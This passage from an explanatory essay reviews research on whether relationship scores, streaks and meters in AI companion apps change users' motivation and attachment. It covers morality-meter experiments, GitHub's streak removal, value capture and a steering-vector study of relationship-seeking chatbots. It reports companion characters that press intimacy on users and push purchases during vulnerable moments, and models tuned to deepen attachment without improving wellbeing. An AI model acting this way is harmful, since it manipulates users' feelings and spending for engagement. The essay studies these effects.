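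Companies gain intimate data and possibly sales from this, as well as players' time. For *Datafication of Digital Intimacy*, Hu and Ge (2025) interviewed Chinese players and examined otome games. They conclude that the games collect intimate data to improve their design and increase profits. *Finding love in online games* (2023) reports that female players who had a stronger romantic bond with a character were more inclined to buy things in the game. A game that brings players back each day to build that bond can therefore also increase sales, though this finding concerns the bond and not any meter.

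Researchers have also asked whether romance games influence what players believe about love. The best-known study is Song and Fox's *Playing for Love in a Romantic Video Game* (2016), which examines Chinese women's identification with the heroine and their bonds with the male characters. Gao and colleagues cite it for the view that romances in the games may indirectly influence players' idealised beliefs about love. They also cite Lei and colleagues (2024), who object that this line of research wrongly confines female players to the context of marriage and having children. That objection concerns how researchers frame the question and leaves open whether the link exists. If it does, the cause could easily be the handsome, attentive heroes and the happy endings, which an otome game would have even without a meter.

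### The Great Fire

To find out what a meter does, researchers have to change the meter and leave the rest of the game alone. *The Great Fire* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) describes a game that the Macquarie team built for this purpose. It is a visual novel, which tells its story mainly through text and still pictures. The player is Frankie, a cinema usher in 1940s rural Australia who has to deal with a murderous villain called Harry.

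*Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames* (Formosa, Ryan and colleagues, 2022) describes a game that takes about half an hour and has eight major choices, each with two options and no time limit. A meter at the top of the screen runs from 100 Evil to 100 Good and starts at zero. The first choice, whether to eat a free sausage, is practice and doesn't move the meter. In the other seven, one option is labeled "+15 Good" and the other "+15 Evil", so players know the effect on the meter before they decide. Picking Good all seven times fills the meter.

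| Choice | What is at stake | "Good" on the intuitive meter |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a wallet lying near a sleeping man, Mick | Honesty against money | Leave it |
| Kick a harmless dog | Nothing to gain | Don't kick |
| Call a coin toss | Nothing | Heads |
| Trip up a young man, Andy, and take his wallet | Honesty against money, with force | Don't steal |
| Pull a lever so that one child dies instead of three | Saving more lives against causing a death | Pull the lever |
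| Hang Frankie's boss by kicking away his chair, to save three strangers | The same, but by Frankie's own hand | Don't kick |
| Shoot Harry after his capture | Revenge against the law | Hand him to the police |

The "intuitive" meter gives Good points to the option that most people find right. The "counter-intuitive" meter swaps every label, so kicking the dog earns 15 Good points. To test its assumptions about what people find right, the team had 42 students play without a meter. Most chose the expected option each time, except over the boss and the chair, where they split evenly.

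*The effect of morality meters on ethical decision making in video games* (Ryan, McEwan and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of a morality meter with a version of the game that had none. Players generally ignored the meter when the right choice was clear, but it could influence them when the choice was morally ambiguous. That influence was weaker if the meter gave Good points for acts that seem plainly immoral.

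The thefts are an example of a clear choice. In *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), Ryan says the team had expected some players to steal if the game labelled stealing as good, and was relieved to find that the label made no difference. About 10 per cent stole whatever the label. Since these players stole regardless of the points, they weren't playing for points, which undercuts the article's description of them as people who will do anything to win.

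The available figures are better evidence that the meter had an effect than of how large it was. Formosa and colleagues cite a comparison of 89 players in which those with the intuitive meter made more intuitive choices overall than those with the counter-intuitive one. If the labels made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. In an interview reported by Kotaku Australia, Ryan said that under the right conditions the meter could turn a 50/50 split on a trolley problem (a dilemma about killing one person to save several) into something like 70/30. He was probably referring to the dilemma about the boss, where students without a meter had split evenly. The 70/30 split looks like the top of the range, not a typical effect.

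In ambiguous cases, players followed the meter as long as its earlier labels had matched their own moral sense. They largely ignored a meter that kept rewarding the wrong acts, but even then they tended to follow it when little was at stake.

In another version of the game, Ryan and colleagues replaced the meter with the percentage of earlier players who had chosen each option. In ambiguous dilemmas, people tended to go along with the majority, even though the percentage gave them nothing to collect. Players who saw the meter may therefore not have been motivated by points. The similar result suggests that they used the meter at least partly as advice, which people look for when they don't know what to do.

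### Players who wanted a guide and players who wanted points

Formosa and colleagues interviewed 25 students, mostly aged about 20, about how they had used the meter. They held 13 interviews, six of them with one student and the rest with small groups. Twelve students had played with the intuitive meter and 13 with the counter-intuitive one. The researchers then sorted the students' comments about the meter into themes.

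Of the coded remarks about the intuitive meter, 32.6 per cent treated it as a moral guide and 18.5 per cent as a score. For the counter-intuitive meter, the shares were 11.5 per cent for guide and 41.6 per cent for score. These are shares of remarks, not of players, so talkative students count for more. Still, the reversal is large, and it makes sense because a player who sees the game award Good points for kicking a dog can't use the meter as a moral guide but can still collect the points.

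Some players let the points influence serious decisions. One student with the intuitive meter had 75 points after five Good choices in a row and had to decide whether to kill the boss. Killing him would lose 15 points, and the student noticed that the other option would bring the total to 90, nearly a full meter. A student with the counter-intuitive meter knew that stealing was probably wrong, but saw that it earned Good points and thought, "why not?" Another chose every option marked Good, including kicking the dog, and justified these choices by citing the meter.

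These were the exceptions. Nearly half of all the remarks described ignoring or rejecting the meter, and the proportion was about the same for both versions. Some students were too absorbed in the story to notice it. Others found it simplistic or disliked getting points for a moral decision. Even those who treated it as a score didn't always want a high one. Some tried to stay neutral, and one wanted to see what would happen if they became completely evil.

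According to Kotaku Australia, however, changes to the meter influenced even players who reported ignoring it. Companion-app users who say they don't care about their level could also be mistaken, so a survey of them would probably underestimate the effect.

### From a morality meter to a chatbot

Most choices users make when messaging an AI companion have no obviously right answer, such as whether to flirt, talk about a bad day or ask about the character's invented childhood. These choices are more like the ambiguous dilemmas than the choice about the dog. If people respond to a relationship score as players responded to the morality meter, the score will influence ordinary decisions like these most, and will be less likely to get people to do something they think is clearly wrong.

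Users' trust in the score may also affect how they use it. If it rises when they are thoughtful, they may treat it as a guide to being a good friend. But if an honest message earns 1 point and an empty compliment earns 10, they have a reason to stop trusting the score and just collect points. This extrapolates from 25 students and a different kind of meter, but it suggests that a badly designed scorer could encourage the gaming its designer wants to prevent.

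An affection meter may be harder to dismiss than a morality meter. One student whom the game rated as evil replied that they had made the most ethical decisions. People can judge a moral score against their own conscience, but they have no independent way to check how much Ani likes them, because the app determines Ani's feelings. The high rate of rejection in The Great Fire may therefore not apply to affection meters.

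The Great Fire's meter also differs from a relationship score in what it rewards. It labelled choices as good or evil, and Formosa and colleagues mention nothing that players could unlock by filling it, so the experiments tested a label more than an incentive. A relationship score that unlocks outfits or intimacy adds a motive those players didn't have. But the players saw the exact points before each decision, while users of companion apps usually see the bar move afterwards and have to guess the rule, which should weaken the bar's effect on any single message.

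Scripts also make game romances easier to master. A writer has fixed the options and replies, so a player can look up the right answers in a guide and get the same result as everyone else. A chatbot's user writes each message and the character's reply is new, so a relationship score is harder to exploit with a list of correct answers. The character's warmth also seems more like a response to the particular user, which may make it harder to notice the convention that players recognise in Dragon Age.

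A game's length may matter more than any of this. The Great Fire lasts half an hour, and even Mystic Messenger's story ends after 11 days. Players of a game like Dragon Age usually reach the climax of a romance near the end of the main story, and after that they have little reason to keep raising the meter. A companion app has no set ending, and its developer can always add another level.

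## Do points and streaks add motivation or replace it?

A user who sees a relationship score for years may send more of whatever earns points, enjoy the conversations less for their own sake, and start to care about the number itself. The company may not be able to tell whether the user returns for the conversations or the score, because the user may keep opening the app every day in either case.

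Suppose someone chats with a character for 20 minutes a day because she likes it. The app introduces a score, and she starts chatting for 30. If the developer removes the score and she goes back to 20 minutes, the score gave her an extra reason to chat without reducing her original interest. If she drops to 12 minutes, the score replaced part of that interest. Psychologists call the original interest intrinsic motivation, the desire to do something because it is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation comes from a separate outcome, such as money, praise or points.

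### Points, levels and leaderboards tested separately

In *Towards understanding the effects of individual gamification elements on intrinsic motivation*, Mekler, Brühlmann and colleagues (2017) tested three common game elements separately in an online experiment with 273 people. Each person looked at 15 abstract paintings for five seconds each and typed tags describing each painting's emotional content. The researchers told everyone that the tags would help improve how images are sorted by emotion.

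The researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the task. The plain version had no game elements. In the points version, people earned 100 points for each tag and could see their total. The levels version added a progress bar labelled "next level", with new levels at 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 and 10,000 points. The leaderboard version showed those four totals as the scores of made-up rivals.

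| Version | People | Average number of tags | Tag quality (1 to 3) | Intrinsic motivation (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 68 | 54 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Points | 75 | 64 | 1.39 | 4.5 |
| Levels | 65 | 73 | 1.44 | 4.8 |
| Leaderboard | 65 | 76 | 1.42 | 4.8 |

These averages combine results for two personality types that Mekler and colleagues report separately. People produced about 19 per cent more tags with points than with the plain version, 35 per cent more with levels and 39 per cent more with the leaderboard. The differences in quality and motivation are small enough to be due to chance, and people felt about equally competent in all four versions. Mekler and colleagues conclude that the game elements worked as extrinsic incentives and increased only the quantity of work.

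The version with levels is the closest to a relationship score. Its levels unlocked nothing, yet a bar and a next threshold led people to do a third more of the task, so a companion app's bar may increase messages even when users can't win an outfit. But the experiment took only about 22 minutes, and Mekler and colleagues warn that gains like these may depend on novelty.

In an earlier experiment by Mekler's team, participants also produced more tags with no change in intrinsic motivation. Gamification Research's *Gamification Absolved?* (2014) cautions that this result refutes only simple versions of the idea that points harm motivation, and doesn't prove that they never do.

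A much larger trial suggests that people outside the laboratory also do more of what an app counts. Aulagnon, Cristia and colleagues (2025), in *Streaks to Success?*, randomly assigned 60,000 Peruvian pupils in the fourth to sixth grades to receive different messages about an online maths platform, or none. Messages that highlighted a pupil's streak and personal reminders with encouragement both increased use of the platform more than generic reminders did. The personal reminders were better at getting pupils onto the platform at all, while the streak messages did more to increase use among those already there.

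Among the 1,500 pupils who took a maths test at the end, those who had received streak messages did better than those who had received no messages, but not reliably better than those who had received the other messages. A streak can evidently benefit the user, though a friendly reminder may work about as well.

These results predict that users who are shown a relationship score will send more of the kinds of messages that raise it, especially if they can see the next level, but they give no reason to expect better conversations.

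### Does measuring an activity make it less enjoyable?

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether rewards damage intrinsic motivation. In a typical experiment, some people receive a reward for an interesting task, such as a puzzle, and others do the same task without one. The researchers then let everyone continue or stop, and measure how much they do when no reward is offered.

*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined the results of 128 studies. Many measured free-choice behaviour, meaning how much people did a task when they no longer had to. Rewards for doing the task reduced this behaviour by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing it by 0.36 and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. A drop of 0.40 would put the average rewarded person at about the 34th percentile of people who had received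 nothing. Self-reported interest fell by less, 0.15 when the reward was for doing the task and 0.17 when it was for finishing. Positive feedback raised free-choice behaviour by 0.33 and reported interest by 0.31. Children tended to lose more from tangible rewards than college students did, and to gain less from praise.

The main critics of this view are Cameron, Banko and Pierce, who call the idea of pervasive harm a myth in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*. Cameron and Pierce had concluded from their own 1994 meta-analysis that the negative effects were limited and easy to prevent. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often rewards do harm than about whether they ever do.

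Companion apps offer both rewards and feedback. An outfit that users know they will get at level 3 is an expected reward, and Deci and colleagues found that expected rewards reduced motivation overall. A bar that rises after a thoughtful message is more like positive feedback, which increased motivation. Mekler and colleagues describe a theory that accounts for both results, in which feedback strengthens people's interest if they take it as information about how well they are doing and weakens it if they feel controlled by it. The same bar could therefore encourage one user and put pressure on another.

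Counting how much people do can make them enjoy it less, even without a reward. Jordan Etkin, a professor at Duke University, ran six experiments in which people coloured, walked or read, some of them with a running count of how much they had done. *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes the first experiment, in which 105 students coloured simple shapes for ten minutes. Those who heard how many they had completed as they worked coloured more shapes, but less creatively, and enjoyed it less.

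Etkin then gave people pedometers for a day. Those who could read the display walked further but enjoyed walking less than those whose display she had taped shut, even though all but four of the people offered a pedometer had chosen to wear it. In a similar experiment with 100 people, those who could see their steps were also less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

One of Etkin's reading experiments comes close to testing what happens when a score is removed. She had 236 people read for eight minutes, some with a page count and some without, and then for two more minutes with no count. In those two minutes, people who had seen a count read less than those who hadn't. The count had apparently replaced part of their interest, at least for a short time. In another experiment, with 66 people, those who could check their progress read more pages in eight minutes but were less likely to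 keep reading afterwards.

However, counting pages did not make reading less enjoyable when Etkin described the reading as useful and educational. This may be why the people in Mekler's experiment lost no motivation, since the researchers had told them their tags would be useful. But the experiments differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

Research on athletes who track their training also suggests that people respond to tracking in different ways. *The double-edged sword of self-tracking* (2024) lists effects that earlier studies reported, including less enjoyment of movement and a sense of being controlled by numbers, but also joy and pride. *Commitment to Self-Tracking Among Wearable-Device Users* (2026) notes that tracking benefits some people, depending on how they interpret the data and fit it into their routines.

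If companion users respond like Etkin's readers, people who chat for fun will chat more while they can see a score, but enjoy it less. Once they reach the top level, or the developer removes the score, they will chat less than if they had never had one. People who chat for a practical reason, such as rehearsing a difficult conversation, should see smaller declines. A company that measured only time in the app would not detect the drop in enjoyment. However, these predictions are based on studies of short, solitary tasks, and a character that replies may hold people's interest better than colouring shapes does.

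### GitHub's removal of visible streaks

GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, used to show on each user's profile their current and longest streaks of days with a contribution. On 19 May 2016, it removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) treats the removal as a natural experiment and reconstructs the streaks of 433,138 developers from over 290 million contributions.

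Long streaks became rarer. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4 per cent of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent of those begun in early 2017. Developers also did a slightly smaller share of their work at weekends. Even among those who had kept up a streak of 20 days or more, the share fell only from 24.3 to 24.0 per cent.

The clearest sign that developers had been working for the counter is how often they did the bare minimum. In streaks of 60 days or more, they made just one contribution on 36 per cent of days before the change and 32 per cent afterwards. Before the change, these days were most common towards the end of a long streak, when the developer had most to lose. Moldon and colleagues doubt that such contributions were very useful. A user of an AI companion might similarly send "ok" just to earn a point.

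Some developers kept their streaks going without the counters. Moldon and colleagues identified over 1,600 developers who had joined public challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up their streaks within days after the counters were removed, but others continued, and many of those stopped almost immediately after day 100. They may have tracked their progress in the journals that came with the challenge.

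Friends may also have influenced each other. Before the change, 38.6 per cent of developers with a streak of at least eight days had a mutual connection with another such developer. A year later, 26.5 per cent did. Part of this fall occurred because fewer people had streaks, which also lowered the percentage expected by chance from about 18 to 14. This kind of influence should matter less in a companion app unless users can see one another's scores.

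The study is good evidence that visible streaks got some people to contribute on days when they would otherwise have rested. It can't establish whether the counters had replaced people's interest in programming. Moldon and colleagues had no data from before GitHub introduced the counters, so they couldn't tell whether activity returned to its original level or fell below it after the counters were removed. GitHub also kept a coloured calendar of each user's activity, so developers still had some incentive to contribute regularly.

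Based on this evidence, a streak in Grok probably leads users on some days to open the app, send a single message and leave. If xAI removed the streak, these token visits would probably fall most, while users with their own reasons for talking to the character would probably continue.

### Broken streaks

Missing one day can also put people off an activity they like. According to the University of Delaware, consumer psychology researchers Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch became interested in streaks after a man they knew lost interest in an activity because he had forgotten to log it the week before.

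Silverman and Barasch (2023), in *On or Off Track*, report seven studies of how people respond to records of their streaks. In one, which they also describe in *Consumer Streaks Are Motivating* (INSEAD Knowledge), everyone did four strength exercises in a row, but some people learned that the app hadn't logged the fourth. Of those with a complete record, 66 per cent chose another strength exercise next, compared with 58 per cent of those whose record had a gap. Both groups knew they had done all four, so the difference came from the record.

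Another study used an app for learning Portuguese and Hawaiian. People with an unbroken streak were more likely to continue if the app highlighted it, while people with a broken streak were less likely to continue if the app highlighted the break. Across the studies, a broken streak discouraged people more when they blamed themselves for it and less when they could repair it. Almost half of participants were willing to do something unpleasant, such as watching an advertisement, to maintain or repair a streak.

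Duolingo, the language-learning company, describes its streak as a way to use "loss aversion", people's particular dislike of losing something they have. It also lets users spend in-app currency on a "streak freeze", which protects the streak if they miss a day.

Snapchat's streaks are more like those of companion apps because they involve a relationship. A Snapstreak counts the consecutive days on which two users have sent each other a photo or video. Van Essen and Van Ouytsel (2023), in *Snapchat streaks*, studied 2,483 adolescents in Dutch-speaking Belgium, aged about 13 on average. Those who kept streaks with more people, or for longer, tended to have more problematic smartphone use and more fear of missing out, but the correlations were weak. These correlations can't establish whether streaks cause the problems or anxious teenagers keep more streaks.

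A smaller study helps explain why young people keep up streaks. Bits of Freedom's *New study reveals how young people are influenced by gamification features* (2026) reports a survey of 300 people aged 13 to 21 and interviews with eight. Of the respondents, 86 per cent kept up streaks, but 42 per cent would choose to get rid of the feature. They thought it wasteful to break a high streak and were afraid of disappointing friends. A quarter of those with streaks had paid at least once to restore one, at €0.99 each, and a third said that streaks affected their screen time. Bits of Freedom campaigns for more user control over such features, but it also reports that most respondents noticed no significant effect on their screen time.

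Companion app users with long streaks will probably open the app sometimes when they don't want to, and some will probably pay to repair a broken streak if they can. Others may quit after losing a streak. Users may also fear disappointing the character as they would a human friend, because a developer can write it to complain when they are away.

### Value capture

Silverman and Barasch conclude that people treat keeping a streak as a goal in itself, separate from getting fit or learning a language. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a broader process, which he calls value capture. In an interview about his new book *The Score*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that people with rich and subtle values encounter a simplified version of them, usually a number, and "the simplified version takes over".

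In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) sets three conditions for value capture. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present an explicit version of those values, usually a simpler or numerical one. The person then adopts that version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

In Nguyen's opening example, a relative goes on holiday in Europe with two friends who wear step-counting Fitbits. The friends won't go to the opera because it involves too few steps, and they cancel dinners when they haven't reached their daily goals. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. They had a number for steps but no comparable measure of friendship.

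A relationship score is something like a Friendbit, but it counts only the time and affection a user gives to a character. By Nguyen's reasoning, the user's human friendships would be at a disadvantage, because an evening with a friend doesn't raise the score. This too is a prediction, and it could come true even if no user preferred the character to their friends.

Nguyen's best evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before a magazine began ranking the schools, applicants compared the schools' goals, such as academic research or helping the local community, and thought about what they wanted. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to just want the highest-ranked school they could get into. Some had a practical reason, because employers also look at the rankings, but Espeland and Sauder found that a majority seemed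 to care about rank for its own sake.

People can also keep their stated values while using a number to apply them. Nguyen calls this application capture, and gives the example of an academic who still says she cares about truth but judges each article by its citations. Someone using an AI companion might likewise say they want someone to talk to but judge each conversation by whether it raised their score. Surveying users only about what they value would miss this.

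Many people use numbers without treating them as goals. *Epistemic agency in self-tracking* (2026) reviews nine articles whose authors had tracked themselves to answer their own questions. One author asked whether nicotine would help manage the involuntary movements that came with their Parkinson's disease. The measurements were useful because the results could be unwelcome. But people who publish articles about their own measurements are probably more reflective than most fitness app users.

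Nguyen allows for such cases. He doesn't count it as value capture when someone follows a step count for a few months, considers whether they feel better, and drops the number if they don't. This makes his account more plausible but value capture harder to detect, because a captured user and a reflective one may both walk 10,000 steps a day. The difference appears when the number conflicts with its purpose, as with the people Nguyen describes who keep chasing steps even when it hurts their knees.

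Fitness apps may be another case. *Living well?* (2025), an analysis of posts on X, found people who wanted to avoid logging their food or enter inaccurate data. A false entry makes the app less useful for managing a diet, so it mainly helps someone who cares how the record looks. Caring about the record might be value capture or ordinary shame, and some of the posts were jokes.

The experiments on streaks support only part of Nguyen's account. They show that people value an unbroken record apart from what they have done. But a difference of eight percentage points in the choice of an exercise is far too small to show that a number dominates someone's decisions. Some students also ignored or rejected the meter in The Great Fire, so seeing a score doesn't guarantee that people will adopt it.

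Nguyen does not think value capture is always bad. Many people buy a Fitbit because they want the step count to make them walk more. This defence works less well for a companion app, since few people need extra willpower to do something they already enjoy. It works better for a shy person who uses the app to practise conversation and would otherwise give up.

Nguyen emphasises that value capture stops people from adjusting their goals to suit themselves. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he looked for elegant climbs instead. According to 99% Invisible, academic rankings also made him so bored with philosophy that he nearly quit, before he went back to following his curiosity. Both cases suggest that people can recover from value capture, at least if they notice it.

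Nguyen argues in *Objectivity Laundering* that metrics can hide the fact that there was a choice to make. A companion user may think the relationship score records the character's feelings, when it follows rules that a company wrote. Ani's extracted rules reward flirting, so someone who wanted ordinary company would have to realise that the score measures something else and ignore it.

If Nguyen is right, users captured by the score will choose messages for their points even when they would rather say something else, and will see a pleasant conversation that earns nothing as wasted. The risk should be higher for teenagers, whose ideas about relationships are still forming, though there is no direct evidence of this for companion apps.

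It is also unclear how many users would choose to have a score. Pan, Reiff and Etkin (2024), in *Consumer Demand for Personal Quantification*, found in research with 8,101 people that consumers prefer to measure behaviour that they consider important, controllable and less private. A relationship is important, which should make people more willing to measure it, but it is also private, which should make them less willing. Some people do want a score, since they paste in commands to make a chatbot display one. But wanting a score may not prevent it from making the relationship less enjoyable, because Etkin's volunteers found walking less enjoyable even though they had chosen to wear the pedometer.

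## Does raising the score deepen attachment?

Someone who has spent a year raising a relationship score is probably more attached to the character than someone who started last week, but a year of conversations could deepen attachment without a score. None of the available studies of companion users showed the score to some people and hid it from others. We can learn more from them about how attachment to an AI character develops, which gives some idea of where a score could make a difference.

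### From television presenters to characters that reply

Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl introduced the idea of a parasocial relationship in a 1956 essay on radio, television and film. In passages quoted in Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, ‘stans’, and ‘try guys’*, they define it as a "seeming face-to-face relationship between spectator and performer". Performers go to great lengths to create an illusion of intimacy, but the relationship is inevitably one-sided, and they can only suggest that the feeling is mutual. According to AURA Lab's *parasocial interaction*, Horton and Wohl based this on observing broadcasters, not on experiments. Its example is a long-time viewer who talks back to a news presenter, misses the presenter on days off and may grieve when the presenter retires, although the two have never met.

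Because an AI companion replies, researchers disagree about whether the term "parasocial" still fits. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) summarises the dispute. Some researchers keep the term because the character has no human experience or agency of its own. Others find it too narrow, since a companion can respond to the user, remember earlier conversations and change the course of the next one. A third group studies attachment without deciding whether it amounts to a relationship. Liu's *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* reviews the research on whether the concept applies to AI agents at all. Cambridge Dictionary, which made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, already includes bonds with an artificial intelligence in its definition.

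Television viewers in 1956 knew how they felt about a presenter but had no sign of how the presenter felt about them. When a companion app shows a score, a user who sends a kind message and gains 5 points gets what looks like a sign of the character's feelings, in addition to the reply. The app calculates the points, so they only suggest mutual feeling, but a number may be more convincing than a presenter's smile at the camera. It can also be less flattering, because a user with 12 points out of 100 has evidence against the kind of adoration that a television viewer could freely imagine.

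### Why a score might strengthen or weaken the bond

People often value things more after working for them. A user who took three months to reach level 20 may see the level as proof of a shared history and feel they have earned the character's affection. The score could also lead users to talk about themselves. Ani's extracted rules, for example, award points for talking about hardships and dreams. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies social penetration theory to AI companions. According to the theory, people grow closer through repeated contact in which they share more and more personal information. Someone who brings up a bereavement partly for the points may still feel closer to Ani afterwards.

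The opposite prediction is that a visible score weakens attachment by making the relationship feel like a transaction. A user who knows a compliment earns 5 points may start to doubt their own sincerity, and then doubt the character's delighted reply because it came with the points. The experiments in which people enjoyed walking and colouring less when they could see a count also support this prediction.

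Both predictions could be true of the same person, because attachment to a score is different from attachment to a character. Suppose a user at level 40 is considering a rival app, where she would start again at level 1. She may stay because she would miss the character or because she would hate to lose the level. One way to tell would be to offer her a new character who starts at level 40. If she accepts without much regret, she was mostly attached to the level.

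### Nine months on XingYe

*Gamifying intimacy* (Ge and Hu, 2025) gives the most detailed account of living with a relationship score. It is an autoethnography, a study of a researcher's own experience, and it covers XingYe, a Chinese app that lets users design a character's looks, voice and backstory. The main researcher used the app for at least two hours every day from May 2024 to January 2025, trying casual conversation, emotional support and romantic role play. The researcher also kept a journal of emotional reactions and saved the exchanges.

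XingYe users collect "affection points" by interacting repeatedly with a character. The points unlock new story branches and cosmetic upgrades, and the app also offers random card draws and albums of shared memories. Ge and Hu found that progress depended on consistency rather than skill. A user who comes back every day will advance even if the conversations are dull, much as players advance in a mobile game by logging in.

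Ge and Hu find support for both predictions. They conclude that moving up the levels creates a sense of achievement and investment, which reinforces emotional attachment. But they also argue that the points turn affection into a "grind" and remove its spontaneity, because users have a reason to be consistent instead of genuine. They suggest that users may come to see a missed day as a personal failure. The levels also give users more control, since users can predict how to bring the character closer, which nobody can do with a person.

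These conclusions are useful hypotheses but weak evidence about typical users. The main participant was a researcher who set out to build intimacy with a chatbot and to study how the app turned intimacy into a game. Few users have that goal, and many would not spend two hours a day on it. The two researchers reviewed each other's journals and analyses to limit bias, and describe their findings as preliminary. They didn't measure attachment or interview users who had missed a day.

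XingYe had a relationship score, but Ge and Hu couldn't separate its effect from that of the conversations, the customised character or the card draws, because the researcher never spent a comparable period with the points hidden. If someone feels close to a character they designed and have talked to for hundreds of hours, the affection points may have contributed very little to that closeness.

### An AI boyfriend who moved too fast

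Some users of the Chinese social app Soul complained that an AI boyfriend named "With-you" became intimate too quickly. For *Fast-food Intimacy*, Lai and Cheon (2026) interviewed 16 people, 15 of them women, who had used the character for at least three weeks. They also analysed 56 of his public posts, and Lai kept a diary of her own conversations with him for about four months.

One interviewee had expected to get closer to With-you slowly, but he called her "baby" straight away, and it felt forced. Another told him not to get so close so quickly, and he answered that he was her husband. In one of Lai's diary entries, With-you asks as soon as she logs in whether she missed him and wants to kiss him. When she objects, he says he understands that she is conservative about physical contact. She finds this comforting for a moment, then irritating.

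Lai and Cheon attribute the discomfort partly to a Chinese norm of reserve, under which people earn intimacy by gradually building trust. They contrast With-you with Replika, whose users treated "I love you" as a milestone, according to an earlier study. On Soul, the character often said it early on, so it meant little. Several of the 16 interviewees, but not all, described this discomfort, and people from other cultures may mind less.

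If users value affection more when it takes time, a score that delays it could strengthen the bond. This is the best argument for levels in a companion app, but it supports gradual warming more than a visible score. A character could become warmer over several weeks without the user seeing a number, as in Suzune.

Soul displays a score as a bar labelled "Soulmate", which fills up as the user interacts with With-you. A paid "Accelerate" button fills it faster. Users therefore saw a gradual bar while the character was already calling them his wife. The bar evidently didn't make the relationship feel gradual to the people who complained, perhaps because they focused more on what he said. Ani has a similar mismatch, because her prompt casts her as a girlfriend from the start. But Lai and Cheon didn't compare users with and without the bar, so the bar could have increased the discomfort, reduced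 it or made no difference.

The evidence is clearer that payments made the relationship feel like a transaction. With-you plays a rich, domineering chief executive, and one interviewee wondered why such a man was asking her to pay. Another shared a vulnerable moment and got a suggestion to buy a virtual "teddy bear ice cream". These complaints are about sales prompts, so a score that users can raise only by talking might not provoke them, but one with an "Accelerate" button probably would.

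Interviewees also described benefits. One valued getting an instant reply at two in the morning, another practised dating to gain confidence, and a third, whose mother had died by suicide, found a steady outlet for her grief. The AI's attentiveness could also raise users' expectations of people. One woman said she might prefer not to date if she couldn't find someone like her AI companion.

### A four-week experiment on warmth

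The strongest evidence on what makes people attached to an AI comes from an experiment that had no relationship score. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond over time to a chatbot that seeks a relationship with them. Such a chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences, confides in the user and signals that it cares about them.

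The researchers trained a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model. They could add this pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking, or subtract it to make the model colder and more formal. By varying the amount, they made five versions, from −1 (most distant) through 0 (unchanged) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). Participants couldn't undo the steering by asking the model to behave differently.

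They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, chosen to resemble the census population, to one of the versions. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89 per cent completed the study. The researchers also randomly varied whether people discussed personal topics or British politics, and whether the model could use earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions again a month later.

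The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the distant ones, averaged over the month. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended ("separation distress") | +6.0 |
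| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the differences are good evidence that the model's behaviour can cause attachment. A companion app therefore doesn't need a score to make users attached. The average effects were modest, but people who choose a companion and design its personality might respond more strongly than participants assigned to a generic chatbot.

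People's enjoyment and their attachment moved in different directions over the month. In the first conversation, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only about 4. Feeling understood also declined, by 1.7 points a week across all versions. Separation distress rose by 1.9 points a week, and a little faster with the relationship-seeking versions. The total rise over the three weeks between the first and last weekly measurements was almost 6 points, about the same as the difference between a warm model and a cold one. Most of it came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access.

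Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking something and wanting it, which can occur in addiction. They classified 23 per cent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimate that one more person fell into this group for every 23 who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The figure was one more for every 11 when they compared people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking version to those who discussed politics with a distant one. The classification is based on questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis. A larger group, 45 per cent of participants, came to both like and want the model more.

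At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. Their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 for those who didn't. But people who had used relationship-seeking versions were not reliably more likely to say goodbye than people who had used distant ones, so some participants evidently became attached even to the distant versions.

The month of conversations didn't detectably improve people's wellbeing. Relationship-seeking versions of the model made people feel slightly better right after a conversation, by 2.5 points, but this benefit shrank over time. They had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed personal topics ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be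 because the political conversations helped people, since those who had personal conversations ended up about as well as people who had talked to the model only once.

### How a score could contribute

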